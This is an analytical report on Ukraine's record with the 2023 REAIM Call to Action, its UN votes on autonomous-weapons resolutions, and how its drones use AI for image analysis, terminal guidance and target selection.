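# Ukraine and the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on Military AI

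## The Hague Call to Action and the record of Ukraine's support

The REAIM Call to Action (the Call) is a non-binding text about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. It came out of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague in February 2023. By then Ukraine had been fighting Russia's full-scale invasion for almost a year and was already using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting.

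The Government of Ukraine told the United Nations in 2025, in *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, that it had "supported" the Call. There is little reason to doubt that this is its current position, but it is unclear when and in what form Ukraine gave its support. The submission gives no date, and the Dutch government's list of endorsing countries does not include Ukraine. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters that Ukraine did not attend the summit.

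In this kind of diplomacy, a government endorses a text by declaring its political support for it. No parliament ratifies the endorsement, and a government that later ignores the text breaks no legal duty by doing so. It may still break laws that already bind it, above all international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Because endorsing is so informal, it can also leave very few written records.

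### The summit of 15 and 16 February 2023

The idea goes back to 2021, when the Dutch parliament told the government to take a leading role in setting global norms for military AI. Boulanin gives this history, partly from first-hand observation at the summit, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Until then, diplomats had discussed military AI almost exclusively as a question of autonomous weapons, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

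The usual working definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. This includes a drone that finds a vehicle to attack after launch, but not one that a pilot steers into a vehicle. States have not agreed on this definition. When the chair of the Geneva talks put similar wording into a draft report in May 2023, China objected that it was not clear enough, and Russia objected that the group had not discussed the matter enough.

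The Dutch government wanted a forum for the other military uses of AI, such as command and control, logistics, personnel management, and search and rescue. It presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then held regional consultations and an expert workshop, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Its stated aims, listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*, were to move the topic up the political agenda, involve a wide group of people in working on next steps, and share knowledge. VOA described the meeting more ambitiously, as a first step towards rules like those on chemical and nuclear weapons.

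The Government of the Netherlands counted about 2,000 delegates at the summit, while Boulanin puts the number at 2,500. For two days the public could follow some 25 panels, organised by various institutions, on subjects from drone swarms to nuclear risk. Companies showed their products, and there was a wargaming exercise. On the second day representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met behind closed doors. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the Call at the end of the summit.

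According to a Reuters preview in Rappler, the organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, and the war was expected to be a major topic of discussion. At the summit, Hoekstra spoke of Russia "violating humanitarian law in the most brutal way", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The organisers did invite China because, Dutch officials told AFP, it is a key player in technology and AI. China endorsed the Call, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Sterling gives no reason for Ukraine's absence, but Ukraine was certainly not excluded as Russia was, since the Dutch government openly supported it.

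### What the endorsers put their names to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has 25 numbered paragraphs over four pages. In the first 16, the endorsers mostly state shared views, using verbs such as "acknowledge", "recognise" and "stress". In the remaining nine, which form the call itself, they mostly invite states to write national strategies and principles for military AI, universities to do research, and companies to share good practice. They make one of their firmest promises in paragraph 6, which is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions".

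Paragraph 12 deals with human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, direct and stop what an AI system does. The endorsers "reiterate the importance" of it, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They do not say how much oversight is enough, and states disagree about this. At the Geneva talks three months later, the chair proposed that the people using an autonomous weapon should be able, "where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it. The United States and the United Kingdom replied that humanitarian law does not require this of other weapons. According to Boulanin, states eventually agreed only that "control" was necessary, dropping the word "human".

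The Call does not define artificial intelligence or mention autonomous weapons. Hoekstra and the Dutch government announced a Global Commission whose work would include definitions, but the Call does not mention the Commission.

Nor does the text provide for any monitoring. Endorsers do not have to report on what they have done, no body reviews them, and nothing happens to a state that does the opposite. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, pointed to the lack of enforcement on the day itself in Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*

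The last paragraph of the Call to Action matters most for Ukraine. It reads in full: "We invite all stakeholders worldwide to join this Call to Action." States, companies and universities that missed the summit could therefore join later. But the Call to Action names no office to contact, sets no deadline and makes no provision for updating the list of endorsers. A government could join in 2024 by writing to the Dutch foreign ministry or by saying so in a speech, and outsiders might never find out which it had done.

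### Who endorsed the Call in 2023

Accounts of the summit differ on the number of endorsers. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, told the delegates that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the Call. Sterling also gives "more than 60". Courthouse News reports that 60 countries endorsed the Call and that twenty of the states present did not. Just Security, writing a month later, puts the number at 57, as does Boulanin.

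The lower figure matches the official record. *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), published alongside the Call, lists 57 names. They include China, the United States and several of Ukraine's neighbours (Moldova, Poland, Romania and Slovakia). Ukraine is not on the list, and neither is Russia. The Dutch government does not seem to have published a later version.

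The way endorsements were collected may explain why the minister said more than 60. According to Boulanin, the organisers circulated the final text too late for some states to study it properly, then listed states as endorsers unless they had opted out. Hoekstra's figure could have included a few governments that withdrew before the list was final. This is a guess, and a speechwriter could also have rounded the number up. There is no sign that Ukraine was among any governments that withdrew.

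Under the opt-out rule, an attending state's absence from the list suggests that it decided not to endorse the text. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but are not listed. Israel also attended and did not sign, according to Sterling. A state that did not attend had no such decision to make. Ukraine would probably have been listed by default if it had sent a delegation. Its absence from the list is therefore consistent with Sterling's report that it did not attend, and is not evidence that it disliked the text.

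### The Political Declaration

The Call is easy to confuse with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States presented during the same two days, on 16 February. Corder's Associated Press report, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, described the declaration's guidelines as not legally binding. The Call is not legally binding either, but Just Security noted that neither document refers to the other.

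The Declaration is for states only, and it is a good deal more specific. The February version had twelve guidelines; by November 2023 there were ten measures. The November text, in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an archived copy, provides among other things that states should

- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure that their military AI complies with international law,
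- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons,
- test systems rigorously across their whole life-cycle, and
- build in safeguards, for example the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsing states declare that they "will" implement these measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they are doing. There is still no inspector and no penalty, but one can assess a particular drone programme, at least roughly, against "appropriate and rigorous testing", which is harder to do with most of the Call. The Declaration also includes working definitions, under which autonomy is a spectrum and involves "a system operating without further human intervention after activation".

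Ukraine was not an early endorser of the Political Declaration either. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 besides the United States, and Ukraine was not among them. In its 2025 paper to the UN, however, Ukraine calls itself "one of the endorsing states". A government is unlikely to be wrong about this in a formal paper, so Ukraine probably joined between the November list and the 2025 paper. No public record of the exact date has surfaced.

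### Where Ukraine appears in the record

REAIM has met twice since The Hague, and Ukraine is easier to find in the later records. The Manila Times (2024) named Ukraine among the nearly 100 countries involved in the Seoul summit of September 2024, where officials adopted a "Blueprint for Action". For the 2026 summit in A Coruña, the Spanish government published a list of endorsers with the outcome document, the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

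| Text | Ukraine in the public record | Ukraine's own account to the UN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Call (The Hague, February 2023) | Not among the 57 names from the Government of the Netherlands; did not attend, according to Sterling | "supported" |
| Political Declaration (US-led, 2023) | Not among the 45 names from the U.S. State Department in November 2023 | "one of the endorsing states" |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) | Took part in the summit, according to The Manila Times | "supported" |
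| A Coruña Declaration (2026) | Among the 45 names from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The paper is older than this text |

In the 2025 paper, Ukraine "signed" the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, is an "endorsing" state of the Political Declaration, and "supported" the Call. The difference in wording is weak evidence that Ukraine was less committed to the Call. The Call opens by inviting governments and others "to support the following", so "supported" is the Call's own word for endorsing it. Ukraine uses the same verb for the Seoul Blueprint.

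The Ukrainian government does not seem to have issued a statement in English about the Call in February 2023, though one in Ukrainian may exist. Nine months later, it promptly publicised a comparable step. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), dated the first day of the Bletchley summit, announced the signature and named the deputy minister who represented Ukraine there. The contrast has only limited significance, because Bletchley dealt with civilian AI and a ministry has more to announce when it has sent someone.

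There are three possible explanations for Ukraine's support for the Call, given that it was not among the endorsers. The simplest is that Ukraine took up the invitation in paragraph 25 at some point after the summit, whether or not it told the Dutch government. Another is that it regards its support for the Seoul Blueprint as covering the Call too. The Blueprint is described as "building on the Call to Action" in its own text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. However, Ukraine lists its support for the two texts separately and describes the Call as "agreed at the 2023 REAIM Summit". The third is that the paper was loosely worded and meant that Ukraine had been in favour of the Call all along. Later joining seems the most likely explanation of the three, but the date and manner of Ukraine's endorsement are unconfirmed. A letter in a Dutch or Ukrainian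 ministry's files could settle the matter.

The 2026 endorsement came too late to account for a word that Ukraine used in 2025. Ukraine's present position is better documented, however, because the host government's list names it and the text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again builds on the 2023 Call. The United States and China, both on the 2023 Dutch list, are not on the Spanish one.

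## How Ukraine describes its military AI and votes on rules

Ukraine has backed all three REAIM texts and the Political Declaration, according to its own government or the host government. None of these texts is legally binding. Ukraine has been less consistent on autonomous weapons. It voted for a UN resolution on them in 2023, abstained on the next one in 2024 and did not vote on the third in 2025. In November 2026 it was reportedly among the states willing to accept a new treaty protocol. Ukraine does not seem to have explained these votes publicly, so any account of its motives is partly guesswork.

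### From January 2023 to the abstention of December 2024

A month before the Hague summit, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were a logical next step in weapons development and that Ukraine was doing a lot of research in that direction. One minister's remarks to a reporter about research are weak evidence of government policy, but they were made close to the time of the Call. Ukraine's more cautious statements come from 2025 and cannot show what the government thought of the Call in February 2023.

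That December, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), with 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind states, but they can set up talks. This one asked for little beyond a report by the Secretary-General on states' views. Ukraine voted in favour, as did the United States, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against.

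The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced the Blueprint for Action, which Ukraine says it supported. The Blueprint covers human oversight somewhat more fully than the Call. It calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force.

Three months later Ukraine abstained on the second resolution on autonomous weapons, 79/62, which passed on 2 December by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Comparing the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) with the previous year's shows that seven of the 15 abstainers had voted yes in 2023: Nicaragua, Ukraine, and five NATO members that each border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine (Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania). Ukraine and these five NATO members seem to have talked to each other, though they could also have reached the same view separately.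 Finland, Norway, Slovakia and Moldova all voted yes, so being close to the war was not enough to produce an abstention.

The text had changed between the two votes. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the new resolution mandated talks in New York, open to every state for the first time. Until then the main discussion had been in Geneva under the CCW, where Russia or any other party can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty had an obvious interest in a second forum without that veto. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained had been investing heavily in military AI.

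Ukraine had no general objection to UN resolutions on military AI. It co-sponsored resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had tabled. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, 22 days after the abstention. The resolution covers military AI in general and does not point towards a treaty.

### The 2025 paper to the United Nations

Ukraine mentions its support for the Call in a short paper, which it submitted in reply to a request for states' views under Resolution 79/239. In the paper, the government says it has been "actively developing and applying" AI, including for military purposes, and that it understands both AI's benefits and the "significant risks" of misuse.

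Ukraine's main claim about its own conduct is that it develops and uses military AI "exclusively to strengthen its defence capabilities", under the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. It describes itself as a peace-loving nation with no territorial claims on anyone and as a victim of Russian aggression. It says Russia has "systematically violated" the laws of war, which it believes makes the risks of military AI especially intense.

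The self-defence claim is strong, since the General Assembly has condemned Russia's invasion as aggression and a state under attack may use force to defend itself. But the right of self-defence determines whether a state may fight, while humanitarian law governs how it fights and applies equally to both sides. A defender can use a badly tested targeting system just as an aggressor can. So the claim, even if fully accepted, does not address testing, human oversight or accountability, which are the Call's subjects.

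Ukraine then names six risks to international peace and security:

- Competition to put AI into weapons could set off a more dangerous arms race and, in particular, lead to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention".
- As military AI becomes more complex and more widely used, it becomes more vulnerable to cyberattack and manipulation, which could take away a weapon's ability to be selective.
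- Relying too much on AI for decisions could mean losing human control over critical military processes.
- "Hasty integration of underdeveloped AI" into weapons, above all where target identification is flawed, could have indiscriminate effects and kill more civilians.
- No multilateral framework exists to control the spread of weapons with AI in them.
- Using such weapons without respect for humanitarian law raises serious legal and ethical concerns.

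This list is more specific than most of the Call, and several items would be awkward for any country developing AI weapons during a war. Ukraine is in the kind of competition the first item describes, and it is under more pressure to act hastily than almost any other state. But it describes the risks in general terms, without applying them to itself. It warns about losing human control but doesn't promise to keep it. It names no Ukrainian weapon in the paper and doesn't describe how it tests target recognition, who reviews new weapons for legality, or when a person must approve an attack.

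Ukraine complains that no framework controls proliferation, but it does not ask for a ban or a treaty. It says only that it "stands ready" to join new initiatives on safe, ethical and responsible AI and that it supports discussion across the UN system, including in the Security Council.

Besides the REAIM texts, the Political Declaration and the Bletchley Declaration, Ukraine lists the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the 2025 Paris summit. It adds that it co-sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on AI adopted by then. It leaves out the two resolutions on autonomous weapons, including the one it voted for in 2023. Ukraine says the list is incomplete, and it may have counted autonomous weapons as a separate subject, as UN diplomats usually do. But it could have included the 2023 vote, and omitting that vote avoided drawing attention to its later abstention.

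President Volodymyr Zelensky went further than the paper when he addressed the General Assembly on 24 September 2025. He described an arms race that now included AI and warned of drones that would attack people with no human involved. He said the world needed rules for AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke similarly that day, telling the Security Council that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). But Zelensky also told the Assembly that weapons, rather than international law, decide who survives, so he was asking for rules while arguing that his country could not rely on them.

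### The missing vote of 2025

Six weeks after that speech, Ukraine had a chance to vote on a modest step towards rules. Austria brought its third resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament before the full Assembly votes. The committee voted separately on eleven of the paragraphs, then adopted the whole text on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The official UN record does not list Ukraine as voting in favour, against or abstaining in any of these twelve votes.

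The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/57 on 1 December, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the thirteen states that opposed it or abstained. Ukraine is neither among them nor on the published list of yes votes, so it was one of 16 members that did not vote.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | Result (yes–no–abstain) | Ukraine | Poland | Romania and the Baltic states | United States | Russia |
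|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 79/62, General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Draft of 80/57, First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Did not vote | Abstained | Yes | No | No |

I think Ukraine more likely chose not to vote than overlooked the text, though an oversight is possible with more than 60 texts to get through in a morning. At the same meeting on the morning of 1 December, its delegates cast the only abstention on a resolution about an arms race in outer space. They also joined Israel and the United States in voting against another space resolution, which Russia and China had sponsored, so they were clearly willing to stand almost alone. An oversight would also have meant missing the same text twice, nearly four weeks apart.

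Ukraine gave no explanation in its own name. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the delegations that explained their positions on the draft, including the United Kingdom on behalf of a group of states. The list does not name the group's members, so Ukraine could have been one of them.

The 2025 resolution no longer mandated talks in New York, which had been the new feature of the 2024 text. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states had attended the talks in May 2025, but the new resolution only encouraged "further exchanges". It called on the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Romania and the Baltic states went back to voting yes, though Latvia, Lithuania and Romania still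 abstained on three of the paragraphs. Poland abstained on the whole text again.

The Assembly also adopted a second Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Ukraine was not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained. Ukraine probably voted yes, since it had co-sponsored the first resolution, but the published totals don't rule out another missed vote.

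Russia's objections to this resolution help explain why Ukraine readily supports REAIM. In an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate complains that the sponsors are promoting an exclusively Western approach and objects to the REAIM summits as a format that leaves states out. He also calls it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks, because AI in weapons can reduce errors. Ukraine, which lists six risks, disagrees with Russia on each of these points. The United States also voted against the resolution, although it had backed the 2024 version. Klare quotes its delegation as warning of "a global governance regime".

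### The A Coruña text

Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña text in February 2026, but most of the neighbours that had abstained with it in 2024 did not. The list of endorsing states published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes Romania but not Poland or the Baltic states. The United States and China are also missing from it.

The document, which REAIM calls *Pathways to Action*, is meant to turn the principles of the Call and the Blueprint into practice. It is still an invitation, addressed to companies and universities as well as states, and many of its verbs are soft ("consider", "encourage", "promote"). But it is a good deal more concrete than the Call. Endorsers invite one another to

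- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, in line with the obligations they already have,
- test systems for defined uses and tie each system to the uses for which it has passed,
- train operators before they use a system in operations,
- keep audit trails and have a way of reporting incidents, and
- draw clear chains of command, so that individuals remain responsible.

The text is less definite about human oversight. AI that supports decisions should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", which depends on the operational context, the function, the technology, the operators' training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. A government could therefore defend very different arrangements for a drone over an empty field and for one over a town. Endorsers agree to share information about their policies and legal reviews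 only where national security allows, and a country at war may rarely be able to do so.

The document also takes note of the two UN resolutions on military AI and the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. It does not mention the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, so Ukraine could endorse it without taking a position on the text on which it had not voted two months earlier.

### Geneva, November 2026

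By 2026, the CCW talks had been running for more than a decade. In September that year, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The parties met for a review conference in November to decide what to do next, in particular whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

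After an all-night session, they settled for less, agreeing on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not create legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, reports that Russia led the objections and stalled from the first day. The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding protocol, but diplomats thought it was at least seeking an agreed statement.

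That account lists Ukraine among the European and NATO states that, like China and Iran, expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. (Ukraine is not in NATO.) The account is second-hand, and the quoted phrase covers a wide range of positions. The same account describes Britain, France and Germany as resisting a binding law and preferring a non-binding agreement, so a European state's willingness to have a protocol may not reflect much commitment. Ukraine was not among the seven states that led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The report supports the limited conclusion that Ukraine, unlike Russia, did not try to stop the talks from moving forward.

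### Possible reasons for the pattern

American pressure can explain at most one of Ukraine's votes, the one in 2025, when the United States switched from yes to no. Ukraine relied on American weapons and intelligence, so the switch gave it a reason not to vote yes. But Ukraine had abstained in 2024, when the United States voted yes, and it endorsed the A Coruña text when the United States did not.

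A preference for Geneva over New York explains Ukraine's positions better. It accounts for the yes vote in 2023, the abstention in 2024, when the New York talks appeared in the text, and the reported willingness to accept a protocol under the CCW. It also explains why Romania and the Baltic states returned to voting yes once the text no longer included the New York talks. Ukraine did not return to voting yes, however, and in its 2025 paper it supported discussing AI across the whole UN system. If Ukraine did object to New York as a forum, that was probably not its only concern.

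States could negotiate a treaty in New York without Russia's consent, and Russia could then stay out of it while Ukraine came under pressure to join. Ukraine was in this position with the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which it joined and Russia never did. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave it. Under the CCW, however, Russia can block any protocol, and it could still decline to ratify one it let through. On this reading, Ukraine is happy to endorse texts that bind nobody, is wary of a treaty that might bind only its own side, and risks little by being agreeable in Geneva. This is an inference, but I find it the most plausible explanation of the whole pattern. It is consistent with Ukraine's complaint that Russia systematically breaks the laws of war, though Ukraine does not make the argument in its paper.

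A less flattering possibility is that Ukraine wants to be free to develop autonomous weapons whatever Russia does. Fedorov's remarks in January 2023 and Human Rights Watch's observation about military investment suggest this. Zelensky's call for urgent rules and the first of the six risks suggest otherwise, but neither statement required Ukraine to give anything up. The votes alone fit both this explanation and the previous one, since a government with either motive would have hesitated in 2024 and 2025. The new talks in Geneva might show which is right. If Russia ever accepted binding limits there, Ukraine should accept them too if its concern was one-sided rules, but would look for exceptions if it wanted a free hand.

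## What AI does in Ukraine's drones and targeting

In February 2023, Sterling mentioned only facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting. By late 2026, Ukraine was also using AI to steer drones through the last part of an attack and, in at least one widely used drone model, to pick out targets. In most documented uses, a person still chooses what to attack. Some drones can attack without a person choosing the target, and a former defence minister has said Ukraine is testing such systems in Crimea. But there seems to be no independently documented Ukrainian attack in which software alone selected the target.

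| Use of AI | What the software does | What a person decides | How long a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | Ranks footage and marks likely military equipment | Whether the object is a target and whether to attack it | Until someone fires, and longer if a pilot steers the weapon |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a chosen object and steers the drone into it | Which object to attack | Until impact, or until the radio link fails |
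| Target selection on board | Picks an object of a set type in a set area | The area and the type of target, and in some units each attack | Until impact if the link holds, otherwise until the last contact |

### Software that helps people find targets

The fullest public description of the image-analysis software is in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In 2022, volunteers began training software to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, those cameras had much less to film, so the team switched to drone footage. It later became the Avengers team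 within the defence ministry.

Its software works with VEZHA, a service that streams live drone video to analysts. The software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts see fighting or a column of vehicles before an empty field. It also searches blurred or high-altitude footage for small objects that people tend to miss. At the time of the study, people still did most of the classifying and logging. Their entries go onto the digital map in Delta, the ministry's system that shows units where the enemy is.

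This software affects an attack mainly by directing people's attention. If it marks a tractor as a rocket launcher, an analyst and then an officer can notice the mistake before anyone fires, although an officer in a hurry may not look closely. If it ranks a video stream too low, people may never see what it shows.

Commanders also use software from the American company Palantir. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that the software combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to give them a nearly live picture of part of the front. It cites a *Time* report from early 2024 that Ukraine was using the software to plan operations. Palantir advertises its Gotham platform as an "AI-powered kill chain", but this marketing doesn't show how much Ukrainian commanders leave to the software.

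Published error rates for these systems are rare. One exception is for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. CSIS puts its false-positive rate at 1.6%, and its detections typically reach Delta within 12 seconds. Zvook is an air-defence warning system, so its error rate cannot be applied to software that recognises lorries or tanks from a moving drone.

### Terminal guidance

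Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. Ukrainian soldiers wanted it because jammers send out strong radio signals that disrupt communication between a drone and its pilot, who then loses control and misses. By late 2024, jammers that had once protected only the most valuable equipment were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

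NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units use its drone. In the test, a pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving as the target. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself. The company's system takes over for the last 500 metres. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target. This demonstration for a journalist shows that the function works, but not how often it works in combat.

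Evidence from the front is mostly testimony. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a pilot's account to Reuters of hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank some 20 kilometres away. The pilot, who uses the call sign Mex, said he could not have done it without the extra guidance. His account is good evidence that pilots value the software, but it also shows that a pilot may not be certain what he has hit.

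Terminal guidance is the best-established use of AI in the drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates a Ukrainian demonstration of drones with machine vision to March 2024. The demonstration came a year after Sterling's report, so the "AI-assisted targeting" of early 2023 was probably software for analysts and commanders. In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, still reported that machine vision was used at scale in the war only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

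### A strike in which the radio link fails

This example is hypothetical, but its steps follow the NPR test and the practice CSIS describes. A pilot flies a drone over a road, sees a lorry on the video feed, judges that it is carrying military supplies and selects it. The software then locks on to the lorry. Up to this point, a person has made every important decision, including that the lorry is a lawful target.

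While the link holds, the pilot can still change that decision, for example by steering the drone away if he sees civilians climbing down from the lorry. CSIS found that operators could override the autonomous functions.

Then a jammer cuts the link. The pilot loses both the picture and the controls, but the drone keeps following the lorry the pilot chose. Nobody can now call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up alongside. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. CSIS reports that target recognition works at about one kilometre on average in combat and at up to two in good conditions. At the same speed, those distances would mean 36 and 72 seconds without human control.

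An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and armies have long accepted that. A jammed drone without terminal guidance can also do harm, since it comes down somewhere its pilot did not choose. But a drone is less like a shell if its software can change the target. If the lorry disappears behind some trees and the drone locks on to a different vehicle when the view clears, the software has selected a target the pilot never chose, even though the attack began as ordinary terminal guidance. Whether a drone breaks off the attack or searches for another target depends on how its maker designed it.

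Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 may have been a borderline case of this kind. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. People had chosen the airfields. If the software then found the aircraft, it did more than hold a lock, but the claim comes from Ukraine, which carried out the attack and had good reason to advertise its technology.

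### Drones that can select a target

The Hornet is the clearest case of a drone in Ukrainian service that can select targets. It is a fixed-wing attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, a US company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2026 Ukrainian units used modified Hornets and similar drones against Russian supply routes far behind the front.

In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the Azov Corps, which says it developed these tactics, explains the process. Commanders divide a road into sections and assign one to each unit. Intelligence staff set priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo, and the units send out drones "in hunting mode". The software can recognise the type of target and attack it, and the officer said that all of this "can happen without the involvement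 of the operator".

Asked whether it does happen, the officer said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, that the process can run without one "if necessary", and that the unit's policy is to leave the decision "exclusively" to the operator. The officer called this having a man in the loop, which *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) defines as requiring human approval for any use of lethal force. "Usually" contradicts "exclusively". The most natural reading is that the unit has a rule and sometimes departs from it, though the officer may just have been speaking loosely. The account comes from one anonymous officer and describes the policy of a single corps.

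UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that the drone's software highlights and ranks objects, and that an operator approves selected ones over a satellite link before the drone strikes. This account fits the stated policy.

The operator has a smaller part in the defence ministry's own explanation, from June 2026. Operators fly the drone to a designated area, where the onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). If the target is an air defence position, the software identifies the launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and steers the dive, according to the ministry's account in Konyk's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones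 are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). Neither Konyk nor Euromaidan Press mentions an operator approving the attack. The ministry was explaining the technology to the public and may have left out a step it took for granted, though it could easily have said so if operators approved every strike.

These descriptions are compatible if the Hornet has more than one mode and units use it differently. The important case is then when the link fails before anyone has approved a target, because the unit must either lose the drone or let it choose one. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that a Hornet can select its target even without a connection to the pilot, although he adds that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Jamming therefore gives units a reason to let the drone choose.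 They have another reason when they launch several drones at once, since the operator has less time to consider each target. The Azov officer valued the software partly for making such launches possible.

Russian crews have responded by painting lorries with zebra-like stripes to confuse the software, so they evidently believe that image recognition matters in these attacks. The stripes would hamper software that only highlights vehicles for an operator as well as software that selects targets itself, so their use doesn't establish whether the operator or the software makes the final choice.

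The ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and heat. Neither report of its explanation gives an error rate. Even perfect recognition would leave a problem on supply routes, because a camera can identify a lorry's model much more easily than what it is carrying or for whom. As the Azov officer describes it, people deal with this beforehand, using intelligence about cargo, and again at the approval stage, if there is one.

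### Orders, strikes and success rates

Ukraine publishes many figures about its drones but few about how many use AI. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. There seems to be no public total for AI-equipped drones ordered or delivered in 2025 or 2026.

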